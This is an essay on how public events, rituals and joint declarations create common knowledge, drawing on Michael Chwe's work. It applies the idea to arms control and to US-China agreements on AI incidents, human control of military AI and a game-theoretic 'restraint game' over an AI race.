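Gorbachev announced his troop cuts at the United Nations, so every government that heard him knew that the others had heard him too. A letter to Washington could have conveyed the details, but it would not have given those governments this knowledge about each other. People deliberately arrange public events like his speech, often as ceremonies.

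### What a private message leaves out

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe gives the example of two colleagues, a man and a woman, separated by the crowd on a bus home. An acquaintance on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only with the other. If the man sees the woman look up at the shout, he knows that she heard it. But if he can't tell whether she saw him, he doesn't know whether she knows that he heard it too, and he may stay on the bus. If their eyes meet as the acquaintance shouts, both get off.

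In another version, the person shouting is her boyfriend, and she would join him whatever her colleague did. Her colleague then only needs to know that she heard. Higher orders of knowledge matter when each person's choice depends on the other's, as in the restraint game when the danger cost is above 2.

The same words can be public or private depending on how people send them. Someone who copies an e-mail openly to ten people shows each of them who else received it, while a blind copy hides this. During the 1996 Republican primary, callers working for Bob Dole telephoned more than 10,000 voters in Iowa to attack a rival's tax plan. His spokesman defended the calls by saying they mirrored Dole's television commercials. But a voter who got a call had little idea whether anyone else had, whereas a viewer of the commercials knew that other people were watching them.

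Governments can exploit this difference. Egypt kept the price of a loaf of bread fixed for nearly thirty years, and when President Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots broke out. Since then, the government has gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Anyone could notice a smaller loaf, but they couldn't tell how many others had noticed, which matters because few people want to protest alone.

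### Repetition, dancing and circles

Chwe thinks that rituals serve largely to create common knowledge. A person who hears a line repeated knows that others are more likely to have heard it too. If the words always come in the same order, someone who listened only at the end still knows what someone who listened only at the beginning heard. When people dance as a group, anyone who stops paying attention spoils the pattern, so the dancers can see that everyone is taking part. At a royal procession, each onlooker sees the rest of the crowd and knows that people further along the route will see the same thing.

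Sitting in a circle lets people see each other watching. The kivas of the prehistoric American Southwest, which were probably ritual buildings, were typically round, and people presumably sat in them facing each other. In Fort Worth, Texas, the architect Edward Durrell Stone arranged the seats of the council chamber in inward-facing circles so that audience members could see each other's reactions. Organisers of festivals in the French Revolution also preferred circles. One contemporary admired the circle as a symbol of unanimity, while another liked that every spectator could see all the others. Chwe's theory depends on the second reason.

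People in a circle can all perceive the same thing, and each knows that the others perceived it, but this may not produce common knowledge in the strict sense. *Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, leaves that question open and argues that its account requires only something weaker. Common p-belief would often be close enough.

Common knowledge can also form without a crowd, among friends who know one another. Chwe imagines four people who would each join a protest only if at least three of the four took part. Each tells only their friends about this condition.

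- **Square:** Each person is friends with two of the others but not with the one opposite. Everyone therefore knows that three people are willing. But Anna, say, doesn't know whether the person opposite her is willing. Without that person, her friend Ben would know of only two willing people, himself and Anna, and would stay at home. Anna can't count on Ben, so she stays at home too, and so does everyone else.
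- **Kite:** Three of the people are all friends with each other, and the fourth is friends with only one of them. Each of the three knows that the other two are willing, and that those two know it of each other. All three protest.

Both groups have four friendships, arranged differently. The sociologist Doug McAdam's data on volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer, a civil rights campaign in Mississippi, are consistent with this. People with a close friend among the other potential volunteers were more likely to take part, while having an acquaintance made no difference. Close friends are more likely to have friends in common, so they can more easily know what their friends know. But they also put more pressure on each other, which was McAdam's own explanation. His data don't show whether the friends who took part knew one another, and Chwe suggests that future surveys should ask.

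### What advertisers pay for a large audience

Chwe looked for further evidence in television advertising. Buyers find some products more attractive if other people buy them too. Apple's Macintosh was one, because it couldn't easily exchange data with other personal computers and needed enough users for companies to write software for it. Apple launched it in 1984 with a commercial during the Super Bowl, the most popular regular television programme in the United States. Viewers learned about the computer and knew that a huge number of other people had just learned about it too.

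Between 1989 and 2000, Super Bowl advertisers ran 86 commercials for beer and 71 for soft drinks, but only two for batteries and two for motor oil. The number of men watching might explain the beer ads, but it explains the soft drink ads much less well.

To test the idea more carefully, Chwe compared 119 brands that advertised on three American networks in October 1988, February 1989 and July 1989. He classed 18 of them as social, meaning that people are more likely to buy them if others do.

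| | Social brands (18) | Other brands (101) |
|---|---|---|
| Average audience for a commercial | 7.1 million households | 5.6 million households |
| Average cost per thousand households | $10.20 | $5.40 |

Social brands chose more popular programmes and paid nearly twice as much to reach each household. Much of the price difference came from who was watching. When Chwe adjusted only for the month, social brands paid $4.29 more per thousand households. The difference fell to $1.17, or about 20%, when he also adjusted for viewers' age, sex, income and region, and for how many households saw at least one commercial during the month. With the same adjustments, advertising on a programme with 2.6 million more viewing households cost 10 to 15% more per household.

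Popular programmes might be expensive for other reasons. Viewers may remember the commercials better, for example, or the networks may be able to negotiate higher prices. Chwe replies that this wouldn't explain why social brands in particular pay more. The reply is good, but his data support it only weakly. Thirteen of the 18 social brands were beers, and he accepts that he may have measured the cost of reaching beer drinkers. The prices were also estimates based on reports from the networks, not on actual sales. Even if he is right about the prices, they show that advertisers valued a large simultaneous audience but don't prove that viewers thought about each other.

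A study of a soap opera comes closer to showing an effect on the audience. According to CASBS, a research centre at Stanford University, the programme had an effect when people heard it over a village loudspeaker or in community meetings, and it seemed to work only when each person knew that others had heard it. This fits Chwe's theory, although people who hear a programme together may also be more likely to discuss it afterwards.

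### Feeling and meaning

Another explanation is that rituals work through emotion. Eugene d'Aquili and Charles Laughlin argued that rhythm and repetition bring a group into a similar state of arousal and make its members feel united. Chwe answers that if arousal were enough, people could be aroused separately and wouldn't need to gather. He also points out that crowds don't necessarily share one mood. When students protesting against the Vietnam War built a barricade across a road, Richard Berk recorded about 250 of them milling around, many arguing over whether it was worth the risk. And people can feel united while apart, as when someone sings the national anthem alone, knowing that others are singing it at the same time.

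Public rituals may also work through emotion. People may be more easily moved in a group, and those who have danced together may trust each other more even if they have learned nothing about what the others know. In the restraint game, that trust would raise a country's confidence in its rival just as evidence would.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz argued that royal processions drew their power from a society's deepest beliefs. Elizabeth I's processions presented her as a model of Protestant virtues, while the Javanese king Hayam Wuruk rode in the middle of his, with a princess representing each point of the compass. Chwe accepts that meaning matters but thinks Geertz overlooked the crowds. Both mattered at public executions, where people could see that everyone else was watching, but what they did depended on what they thought the execution meant. The authorities gathered a crowd to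 frighten it, but sometimes the crowd thought the sentence unjust and rescued the prisoner.

### Do people recognise common knowledge?

Experiments can separate the effect of common knowledge from the excitement of a crowd. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose between working alone and attempting a riskier joint venture that would succeed only if their partner also chose it. Medical Xpress (2015) describes a version in which online pairs played a butcher and a baker, who could combine hot dogs with buns. Participants learned the payoffs privately, from a messenger who told both partners, or from a loudspeaker that both heard. More people attempted the joint venture after the loudspeaker announcement than in either other condition. Thomas and colleagues concluded that people recognize common knowledge as a distinct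 category and take it as a sign that they can coordinate.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who took part in that study, has extended this idea into a much wider theory. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), which he co-wrote, treats coordination as a major form of human cooperation, distinct from altruism because everyone involved gains. His 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, which he introduces in *From Game Theory to Gossip*, applies the theory to money, power and everyday life. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, he thinks people usually just have a sense that the knowledge is "out there", rather than working through long chains of "I know that she knows".

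A public signal can coordinate behaviour even if no one thinks about what others know. Corals, for example, release their eggs and sperm at the same time by responding to the full moon. People who hear a loudspeaker might likewise respond to the signal alone. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, therefore asked people directly what they thought others knew.

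In their first study, 60 people read short stories. In one, two neighbours, Edward and Sally, see a car crash while gardening together. In another version, only Edward sees it, and Sally's roommate tells her that it happened and that Edward saw it. Readers rated, on a scale up to 100, how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs. When the neighbours saw the crash together, the average rating was 88 for Edward's belief that it had happened, and still 73 for a belief with six layers of who knew what.

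The readers also judged whether Edward would be justified in believing a sentence with 18 layers, too many for anyone to be expected to follow. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons in which two security guards saw a student spill coffee.

| | Public event | Comparison | Agreed with the 18-layer belief: public event | Agreed: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Both see the crash together | Only Sally knows that the other knows | 63% | 23% |
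| Study 2 | Both guards see the spill and each other | Each guard sees the spill, but not the other guard | 90% | 18% |

So people draw far-reaching conclusions from a public event without working through every layer of belief, but they also make mistakes. When neither guard could see the other, viewers should have rated beliefs about the other guard's beliefs near zero, but the average rating was between 30 and 36. De Freitas and Pinker made a similar mistake while designing the research, crediting a character with one layer of belief too many until Huang noticed.

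In the restraint game, this kind of mistake could hurt a country that holds back because it wrongly assumes its rival knows it is alarmed. The same mistake could also help two countries coordinate on restraint with less information than the theory requires.

These results support Pinker's claim about how people think, but they are weaker evidence of how much publicity changes what people do. Participants in the 2026 studies judged fictional characters and had nothing at stake. Pinker is also an author of all three papers, so more independent evidence would help. Public information made little difference in Heinemann and colleagues' experiments, where students played for money. But the private hints in those experiments were all close to the true number, so the students already had a fair idea of what others had seen.

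People may be worst at judging common knowledge in unfamiliar settings. Chwe describes a research laboratory where staff could see each other through cameras and screens. One evening two colleagues were changing for jujitsu. The man hung his jacket over his camera, so the woman could no longer see him, and she forgot that he could still see her. In person, if she couldn't see him, he almost certainly couldn't have seen her.

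### When the audience is a government

Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident and news channels show it around the world. Officials in North and South all watch the coverage and know that their counterparts are watching. That may be enough to make the accident common knowledge among the officials, but the leaders decide whether to race. North's leader can't see whether anyone told South's leader about the accident, or whether the briefing played it down.

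The two governments may also interpret the accident differently. One might conclude that the technology is dangerous, and the other that its rival's engineers are careless. Rival governments often lack the sort of shared understanding that Chwe illustrates with an example from David Laitin's work on Nigeria. In 1976, a proposal for a federal Islamic court of appeal threatened to cause a religious conflict there. The Yoruba, in the west of the country, were evenly divided between Christians and Muslims, but they were used to organising politically by ancestral city. Yoruba Christians knew that Yoruba Muslims wouldn't take the dispute as a call to fight, and vice versa, and Yoruba delegates helped prepare a compromise.

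Domestic audiences also complicate how a rival interprets a public statement. Chwe notes that "Yes, I will marry you" means something different in private from what it means in front of friends. When a leader speaks about the accident on television, the rival may suspect that the speech is mainly for voters. Citizens also learn about each other from public events. In a 1972 survey, 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72% thought that most white people in their area did. If people were similarly wrong about their neighbours' support for an AI race, a widely watched accident could reveal how many of them wanted restraint and make it easier for a leader to hold back. The accident could also rally them behind a leader who blamed the rival.

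A government that controls the media can keep much of this common knowledge from forming. Censors usually crack down hardest on public communication, such as mass meetings, flags and graffiti, because it shows people what others know. In a closed country, engineers at several companies might each notice a dangerous fault without learning that the others had noticed it. Officials there can still watch foreign news, so censorship may do little to keep the leader from learning of the danger. But it leaves the rival with less evidence of whether the public would support restraint.

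Even modest doubts add up. Suppose North thinks there is an 80% chance that South's leader has heard about the accident. If he has, there is an 80% chance that he finds it alarming, and if he does, an 80% chance that politics at home allow him to hold back. Otherwise South races. South has the same doubts about North. The restraint game then gives these results:

| What each side still doubts about the other's leader | Highest confidence in restraint | Danger cost needed for restraint |
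|---|---|---|
| Whether he has heard, is alarmed and can hold back | 51% | 3.9 |
| Whether he is alarmed and can hold back | 64% | 3.1 |
| Only whether he can hold back | 80% | 2.5 |

A direct conversation between the leaders would remove any doubt that both had heard. To settle whether both were alarmed, they would probably also need experts who could agree on what had gone wrong.

South also has a reason to exaggerate its own accidents, or even stage one, to frighten North into restraint, because a country that races gains when its rival holds back. An accident that neither government could have arranged would be more convincing, particularly if investigators from both countries could examine it together.

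## Joint declarations by rival leaders

When two leaders discuss a danger in private, each learns what the other has heard. Their generals, legislatures and successors learn much less, and neither leader can later prove what the other said. A declaration that both leaders publish together can reach all these people at once.

Two separate statements don't create common knowledge as well as a joint declaration does. Suppose North's leader warns on Monday that advanced AI might escape human control, and South's leader remarks on Thursday that AI carries serious safety risks. Although everyone can read both speeches, South's leader may not have read North's, and by "safety risks" he may have meant faulty self-driving cars rather than AI escaping human control.

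If the leaders instead sign one sentence that begins "The two sides agree", each knows exactly which words the other approved. Their officials will have argued over the draft, so neither leader can easily claim not to have noticed what was in it. Because the sentence describes both sides, South's leader signs a statement that he sees the danger and that North does too.

Others, such as allies and voters, can also quote a joint text against either leader. Suppose their reaction costs a country 0.5 if it races after signing. In the restraint game, the gain from racing then falls from 2 to 1.5. At a danger cost of 4, the critical confidence falls from 50% to 37.5%. At a danger cost of 1, the penalty would have to be at least 1 for restraint to do as well as racing, even for a country certain that its rival would show restraint.

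Strictly speaking, a joint declaration makes it common knowledge only that both leaders put their names to it, not that they believe it. A useful test is to ask what would follow if both were sincere. The answer might be that both see a particular danger, that both are committed to doing something about it, or only that they are talking to each other.

### The sentence from Geneva

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. In their joint statement, the two sides agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

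Reagan had been using that sentence since 1982, and in his 1984 State of the Union address he directed it to the Soviet people. Leonid Brezhnev had told a party congress in 1981 that it was madness to expect to win a nuclear war. Both governments had stated the view publicly for years, but each had reason to doubt the other. In 1982 American newspapers reported that Pentagon officials had written in a planning document that the United States must be able to prevail in a long nuclear war. American hawks quoted Soviet military writers who planned for victory. At Geneva, Gorbachev accepted Reagan's sentence as his own, which made it harder for either side to dismiss the other's words as propaganda.

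By the test above, the danger became about as close to common knowledge as a text can make it, because the sentence was short and left little room for different readings. The statement's commitment that neither side would seek military superiority was less successful, because the two leaders had not agreed on what counted as seeking it. Reagan continued his missile defence programme, which Gorbachev saw as a bid for superiority, and their 1986 summit in Reykjavik broke down over it.

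Historians usually credit the Geneva summit with starting a working relationship between the two men, not with reducing weapons. It is hard to say how much one sentence contributed to that relationship. The treaty abolishing a class of missiles came two years later, when each side had much more evidence about the other than the joint statement.

### Five governments and a war

On 3 January 2022, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly affirmed for the first time the Geneva statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They added that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war.

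Seven weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences unlike any in its history. Three days later, he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto special alert.

Putin's threats didn't contradict the statement, so they don't prove that it was worthless. A nuclear threat frightens people only if they think nuclear war would be ruinous, and the five governments had just agreed that it would be. They had not promised to refrain from threats, and Russia could claim that it was deterring outside interference, which the statement seemed to allow. The restraint game leaves out such threats, because in it the danger only discourages a country from racing. In a confrontation over territory, common knowledge of the danger may instead help whichever side seems more willing to risk nuclear war.

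The January 2022 joint statement gave other governments a text to quote. Russia's foreign ministry reaffirmed it in a statement that November, so the Russian government apparently cared about seeming to honour it. It is unclear from this whether the joint statement made the use of nuclear weapons any less likely.

Putin endorsed the sentence again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, this time with Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Xinhua's text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the limits of international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed the Geneva sentence and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

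This put on record that Russia still accepted the sentence after its threats over Ukraine, though nobody learned anything new about nuclear war from it. The promised dialogue may be modest. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state-linked newspaper Global Times, carried the view that three-way nuclear negotiations are neither fair nor realistic for now because China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

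### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi made the first declaration of this kind about AI in November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, calls this a joint statement, though each government published the words in its own account of the meeting.

Biden and Xi had endorsed a dialogue on AI a year earlier, and officials from the two countries met in Geneva in 2024 without significant results. Sullivan (2026) recounts in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, although hardly any reasonable person would argue for giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He says Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China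 would visibly separate itself from Russia by agreeing to it.

That last detail makes the sentence slightly better evidence than most declarations. If agreeing did China some diplomatic harm, the sentence was not pure cheap talk. Sullivan is defending his own record when he calls the result significant, but his account gives a reason to agree.

The two governments made a principle common knowledge and came close to a commitment, but a government can recognise a need without promising to meet it. "Human control" is also vague. It could mean that a president decides with the help of advisers, or that an officer has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation. American and Chinese experts ran into this kind of problem in unofficial meetings. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons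 and be responsible for it. They also saw that they needed a shared glossary of AI terms to understand exactly what the other side meant.

Neither government can easily check what the other does. Sullivan points out that it is harder to discern what an algorithm can do than to count missiles. That difficulty may not matter much here, because most governments have little to gain by letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. In the restraint game, if doing so brought an advantage of only 0.2 against a danger cost of 4, a country would keep humans in charge if it were just 5% confident that its rival would too. A race to build more powerful AI offers a much larger advantage, so the success of the 2024 sentence is weak evidence that a similar sentence could restrain such a race.

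### Two lists from one summit

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

They met again in Washington in September, and each government published its own list of what they had agreed instead of issuing a joint declaration. The American list is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese list appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

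| | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| New communication channel | for SI incidents | for AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | no such item |
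| Iran | can never have a nuclear weapon | should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |

The passages on AI match so closely, except in what they call the technology, that officials presumably worked from one draft. Trump wrote afterwards that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry replied only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. Xinhua's Chinese-language list, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence when it refers to the talks.

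The Trump administration's use of "super intelligence" for AI of any kind may be only a matter of taste, but it could also cause confusion, because many researchers keep the word for systems far more capable than people. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about the US-China AI dialogue in November, the Russian state agency Sputnik expanded his "SI" to "superintelligence" in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). An official who read "SI" that way might think the new channel was meant only for accidents with extremely advanced systems.

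"Incident" is a more serious problem because neither list defines it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Without an agreed threshold, silence is hard to interpret. Suppose South has a 10% chance of a dangerous accident in any year. If South would report nine such accidents out of ten, a year of silence lowers North's estimate of the chance that one occurred to about 1%. If South defined "incident" so narrowly that it would report only four out of ten, the estimate would fall only to about 6%.

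Even the reference to the next exchange was ambiguous. The Korea Times took it to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, while the Chinese list places it under the new dialogue between the two governments. Bessent, speaking only for his own government, described the plans more fully in his November speech. He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

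So the September lists made it common knowledge that talks exist and that both governments say AI has risks, but they did not name any risk. The leaders' remarks at the time don't by themselves show whether the two men were worried about the same thing. Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. At the White House, Xi said AI development must always be under human control.

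Setting up talks still has some value. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts valued the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating. A government that receives a warning through an established channel at least knows who sent it.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). If both governments meant it, this would be a much broader commitment than the 2024 sentence about nuclear weapons.

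But the American broadcaster VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The declaration Trump and Xi issued with Putin that day does not mention AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua reports no agreement about military decisions, and none of the remarks it attributes to Trump concern AI. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, while the United States had not yet published its own account.

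Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would require a person to take part each time an AI system picked a target, while the second would let a commander approve an offensive and then leave the choice of targets to machines. An American officer and a Chinese officer who had both heard about the agreement might follow different rules, each believing that the other's rule was the same as their own.

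Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He also thinks China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, which would give it a reason to interpret "involved" loosely. An American commander who expected this would have the same reason to interpret the word loosely.

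Trump gave a third description at the White House on 20 November, saying that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it fits his own remarks about human control, but there is no quotation from him agreeing to it. If China later gave an AI system the authority to begin an attack, American officials could cite only an interview with one of their own colleagues. China's silence about the interview would also be weak evidence that he agreed. According to Mint, Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim in September that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", and a government may let such claims pass to avoid an argument.

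By the test used here, Trump and Xi created less common knowledge in Shenzhen than Biden and Xi did in 2024. Both governments have publicly discussed human control of AI, and both know that talks will continue. Trump and Xi may each know that they made a commitment about military operations, but their armed forces cannot be nearly as sure. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. If they then published Bessent's second sentence in both languages, it would create more common knowledge than his interview did, even without further detail.

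### Whether words are enough

The usual objection to declarations is that they are cheap talk. A country that plans to race will sign any declaration that might persuade its rival to hold back, so its signature gives no information about its plans.

This is correct, but signing can still have an effect. In a coordination game, a country that expects its rival to keep to the declaration does best to keep to it too, so each has some reason to expect restraint. The declaration can work much like a phone call between the married couple lost in the department store, in which one tells the other "second floor". It would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by breaking it whatever its rival does.

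Suppose North thinks there is a 30% chance that South would race whatever it expected North to do. If South isn't that kind of country, North thinks there is a 60% chance that it will hold back, since South may not trust North. North's confidence that South will hold back is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. At a danger cost of 4, North needs 50% confidence to hold back itself, so it races. Then suppose both leaders sign a clear declaration of restraint. Any kind of South would sign, so North still sees a 30% chance that South will race regardless. But a South that only wants to match its rival now has more reason to expect restraint from North. If this raises the 60% to 90%, North's confidence rises to 63%, and it holds back.

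The declaration works in this example without revealing anything about South's motives. It would fail if North initially believed there was a 60% chance that South would race regardless, because nothing South signed could then raise North's confidence in South's restraint above 40%. A declaration can therefore overcome mistrust between two countries that would both rather cooperate, but it can't do much about a strong suspicion that one of them wouldn't.

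What leaders say and do around a declaration affects that suspicion. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. At the regional summit there, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, VOA reports. On 20 November, he talked about joint safeguards but also said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times. A rival who believes that sentence will expect a country to race hard. In the restraint game, raising the winner's payoff from 9 to 17 doubles the gain from racing, from 2 to 4. With a danger cost of 4, a country would then hold back only if it were completely certain that its rival would too.

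These things don't make the talks insincere. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Bessent similarly insisted that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. Two countries could keep humans in charge of their weapons while racing to build better AI, just as the Cold War powers agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war and went on building missiles. The agreement is therefore not evidence that either government would slow its AI development.

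The incident channel could eventually provide better evidence. Suppose North thinks there is a 50% chance that South would show restraint if North did. South then has an accident that it could have hidden. If a South willing to show restraint would report the accident 80% of the time, and a South that is racing would report it only 30% of the time, a report raises North's confidence from 50% to 73%. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

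## Revealing a capability to change a rival's beliefs

A government whose rival puts little trust in its words can show that rival what it is able to do. Threats often need this kind of support, because a threat deters only someone who knows about it and believes it. A guard dog behind a door, for example, doesn't deter a burglar who doesn't know it is there, even if it bites him after he breaks in.

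The side making the threat must also know that its rival knows of it. Suppose the danger cost in the restraint game is 4, and North can sabotage South's AI project in a way that would reduce South's payoff by 3 if South raced. Restraint is then better for South whatever North does, so South will hold back if it knows of the threat and believes it. But North will hold back only if it is at least 50% confident that South will. Suppose North thinks there is a 30% chance that South has learned of the threat, and a 20% chance that South would hold back without knowing of it. North's confidence is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%, so it races. If South has learned of the threat, North has already deterred it, but by racing North gets 3 instead of the 5 it would get by holding back.

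If South races, North also can't tell whether South is defying the threat or has never heard of it. A clearer warning might stop South, but only if South didn't know about the threat.

### The doomsday machine that Moscow kept secret

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States attacks, but puts off announcing it. A rogue American general then orders an attack.

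Two decades later the Soviet Union had something a little like it. On 13 November 1984, according to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The Soviets were trying out Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, a secret system meant to guarantee retaliation even if a nuclear strike had wiped out their leaders, but the launches looked like an ordinary test. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* says that Perimeter came into service in 1985 and has been an open secret since 1993.

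Experts disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Blair wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads by itself once the top commanders were dead. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, says that it did not respond automatically and only used rockets to carry launch orders to the missile silos if other lines of communication failed. On either account, it made retaliation more likely after a strike on Moscow.

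But while Perimeter was secret, it couldn't deter a strike on the Soviet leaders, because an American planner who hoped that killing them would prevent retaliation had no reason to reconsider. The Americans had even watched the test, but didn't understand what they were seeing. Something other than Perimeter must explain why they never attacked.

Neatorama's *The Soviets Made A Real Doomsday Device In The 80s* (2017) reports one explanation for the secrecy around Perimeter, that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who gets a doubtful warning of an attack may feel he has to launch before his missiles and chain of command are destroyed. If he is confident that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait to see whether the attack is real. For this purpose, only people in Moscow had to know about Perimeter. Telling the Americans would still have had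 some value, since they would have had less reason to fear a hasty Soviet launch.

At least one Soviet official saw value in telling the adversary about a retaliatory system. Podvig reproduces part of a 1985 Central Committee document by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the committee's military industry department. Belyakov complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had received too little attention, and added in brackets "with a notification to the adversary". According to Podvig, the Soviet Union never built that system.

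### What to show and what to hide

Perimeter would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it, but some capabilities become less effective once a rival learns of them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that a new tank still works after the enemy learns of it, but a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may become useless, because the enemy can fix the flaw. They call the second kind of capability clandestine. A government that keeps such a capability hidden gets no deterrence from it. If the government only claims to have it, the rival may not believe the claim, and if the government demonstrates it, the rival may work out how to counter it.

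In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that states should still reveal some of these capabilities. The choice depends mainly on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how easily the rival could respond.

| | Rival could counter it quickly | Rival would counter it slowly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| The only way to do the job | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| One of several ways | Depends on the case | Reveal |

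An example with invented numbers shows why both considerations matter. Suppose a country would lose 10 units in a war without its secret weapon and 6 with it. If it hides the weapon, the chance of war is 10%, so its expected loss is 0.6. Revealing the weapon cuts the chance of war to 7% and the expected loss to 0.42. But if the rival then finds a countermeasure, the chance of war returns to 10% and the loss in a war to 10, so the expected loss rises to 1. Revealing the weapon is therefore better than hiding it only if the chance of a countermeasure is below about 31%. If the country had a second weapon that would limit its loss to 7 when the first was countered, that threshold would rise to about 64%.

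Green and Long's example of a capability to conceal is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military command systems. It exploited weaknesses that the Soviets could probably have fixed fairly easily. By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The release revealed to the Soviets that the Americans were listening, but the United States had other sources, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

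The value of revealing a capability also depends on timing. In wartime, a state will simply use the capability. In a crisis, revealing it may make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix the weakness and return in two years. Green and Long think revealing works best in a long peacetime competition, where it can influence what the rival decides to build.

### Finding Soviet submarines

Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, which Long describes in a 2021 *International Security* podcast, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*. In the 1960s the United States was good at finding these submarines, and few other sources could warn it as early that the Soviets were preparing for a major war. The United States also thought the Soviets could fix the problem if they learned of it, for instance by making their submarines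 quieter. The American navy therefore guarded the secret closely.

John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, and his accomplices gave it away. The Soviets responded by building missiles with a much longer range, so that their submarines could stay close to home under the protection of other forces. It took the United States years to recover some of its ability to track them. (The spies may not be the whole explanation. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thinks that longer-range missiles also let the Soviets indulge an old preference for defence.)

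The Americans took some time to find out what had happened. Meanwhile, the Soviets knew that the United States could find their submarines, but the United States didn't know that they knew. It was losing its military advantage without being able to use the Soviets' knowledge for deterrence.

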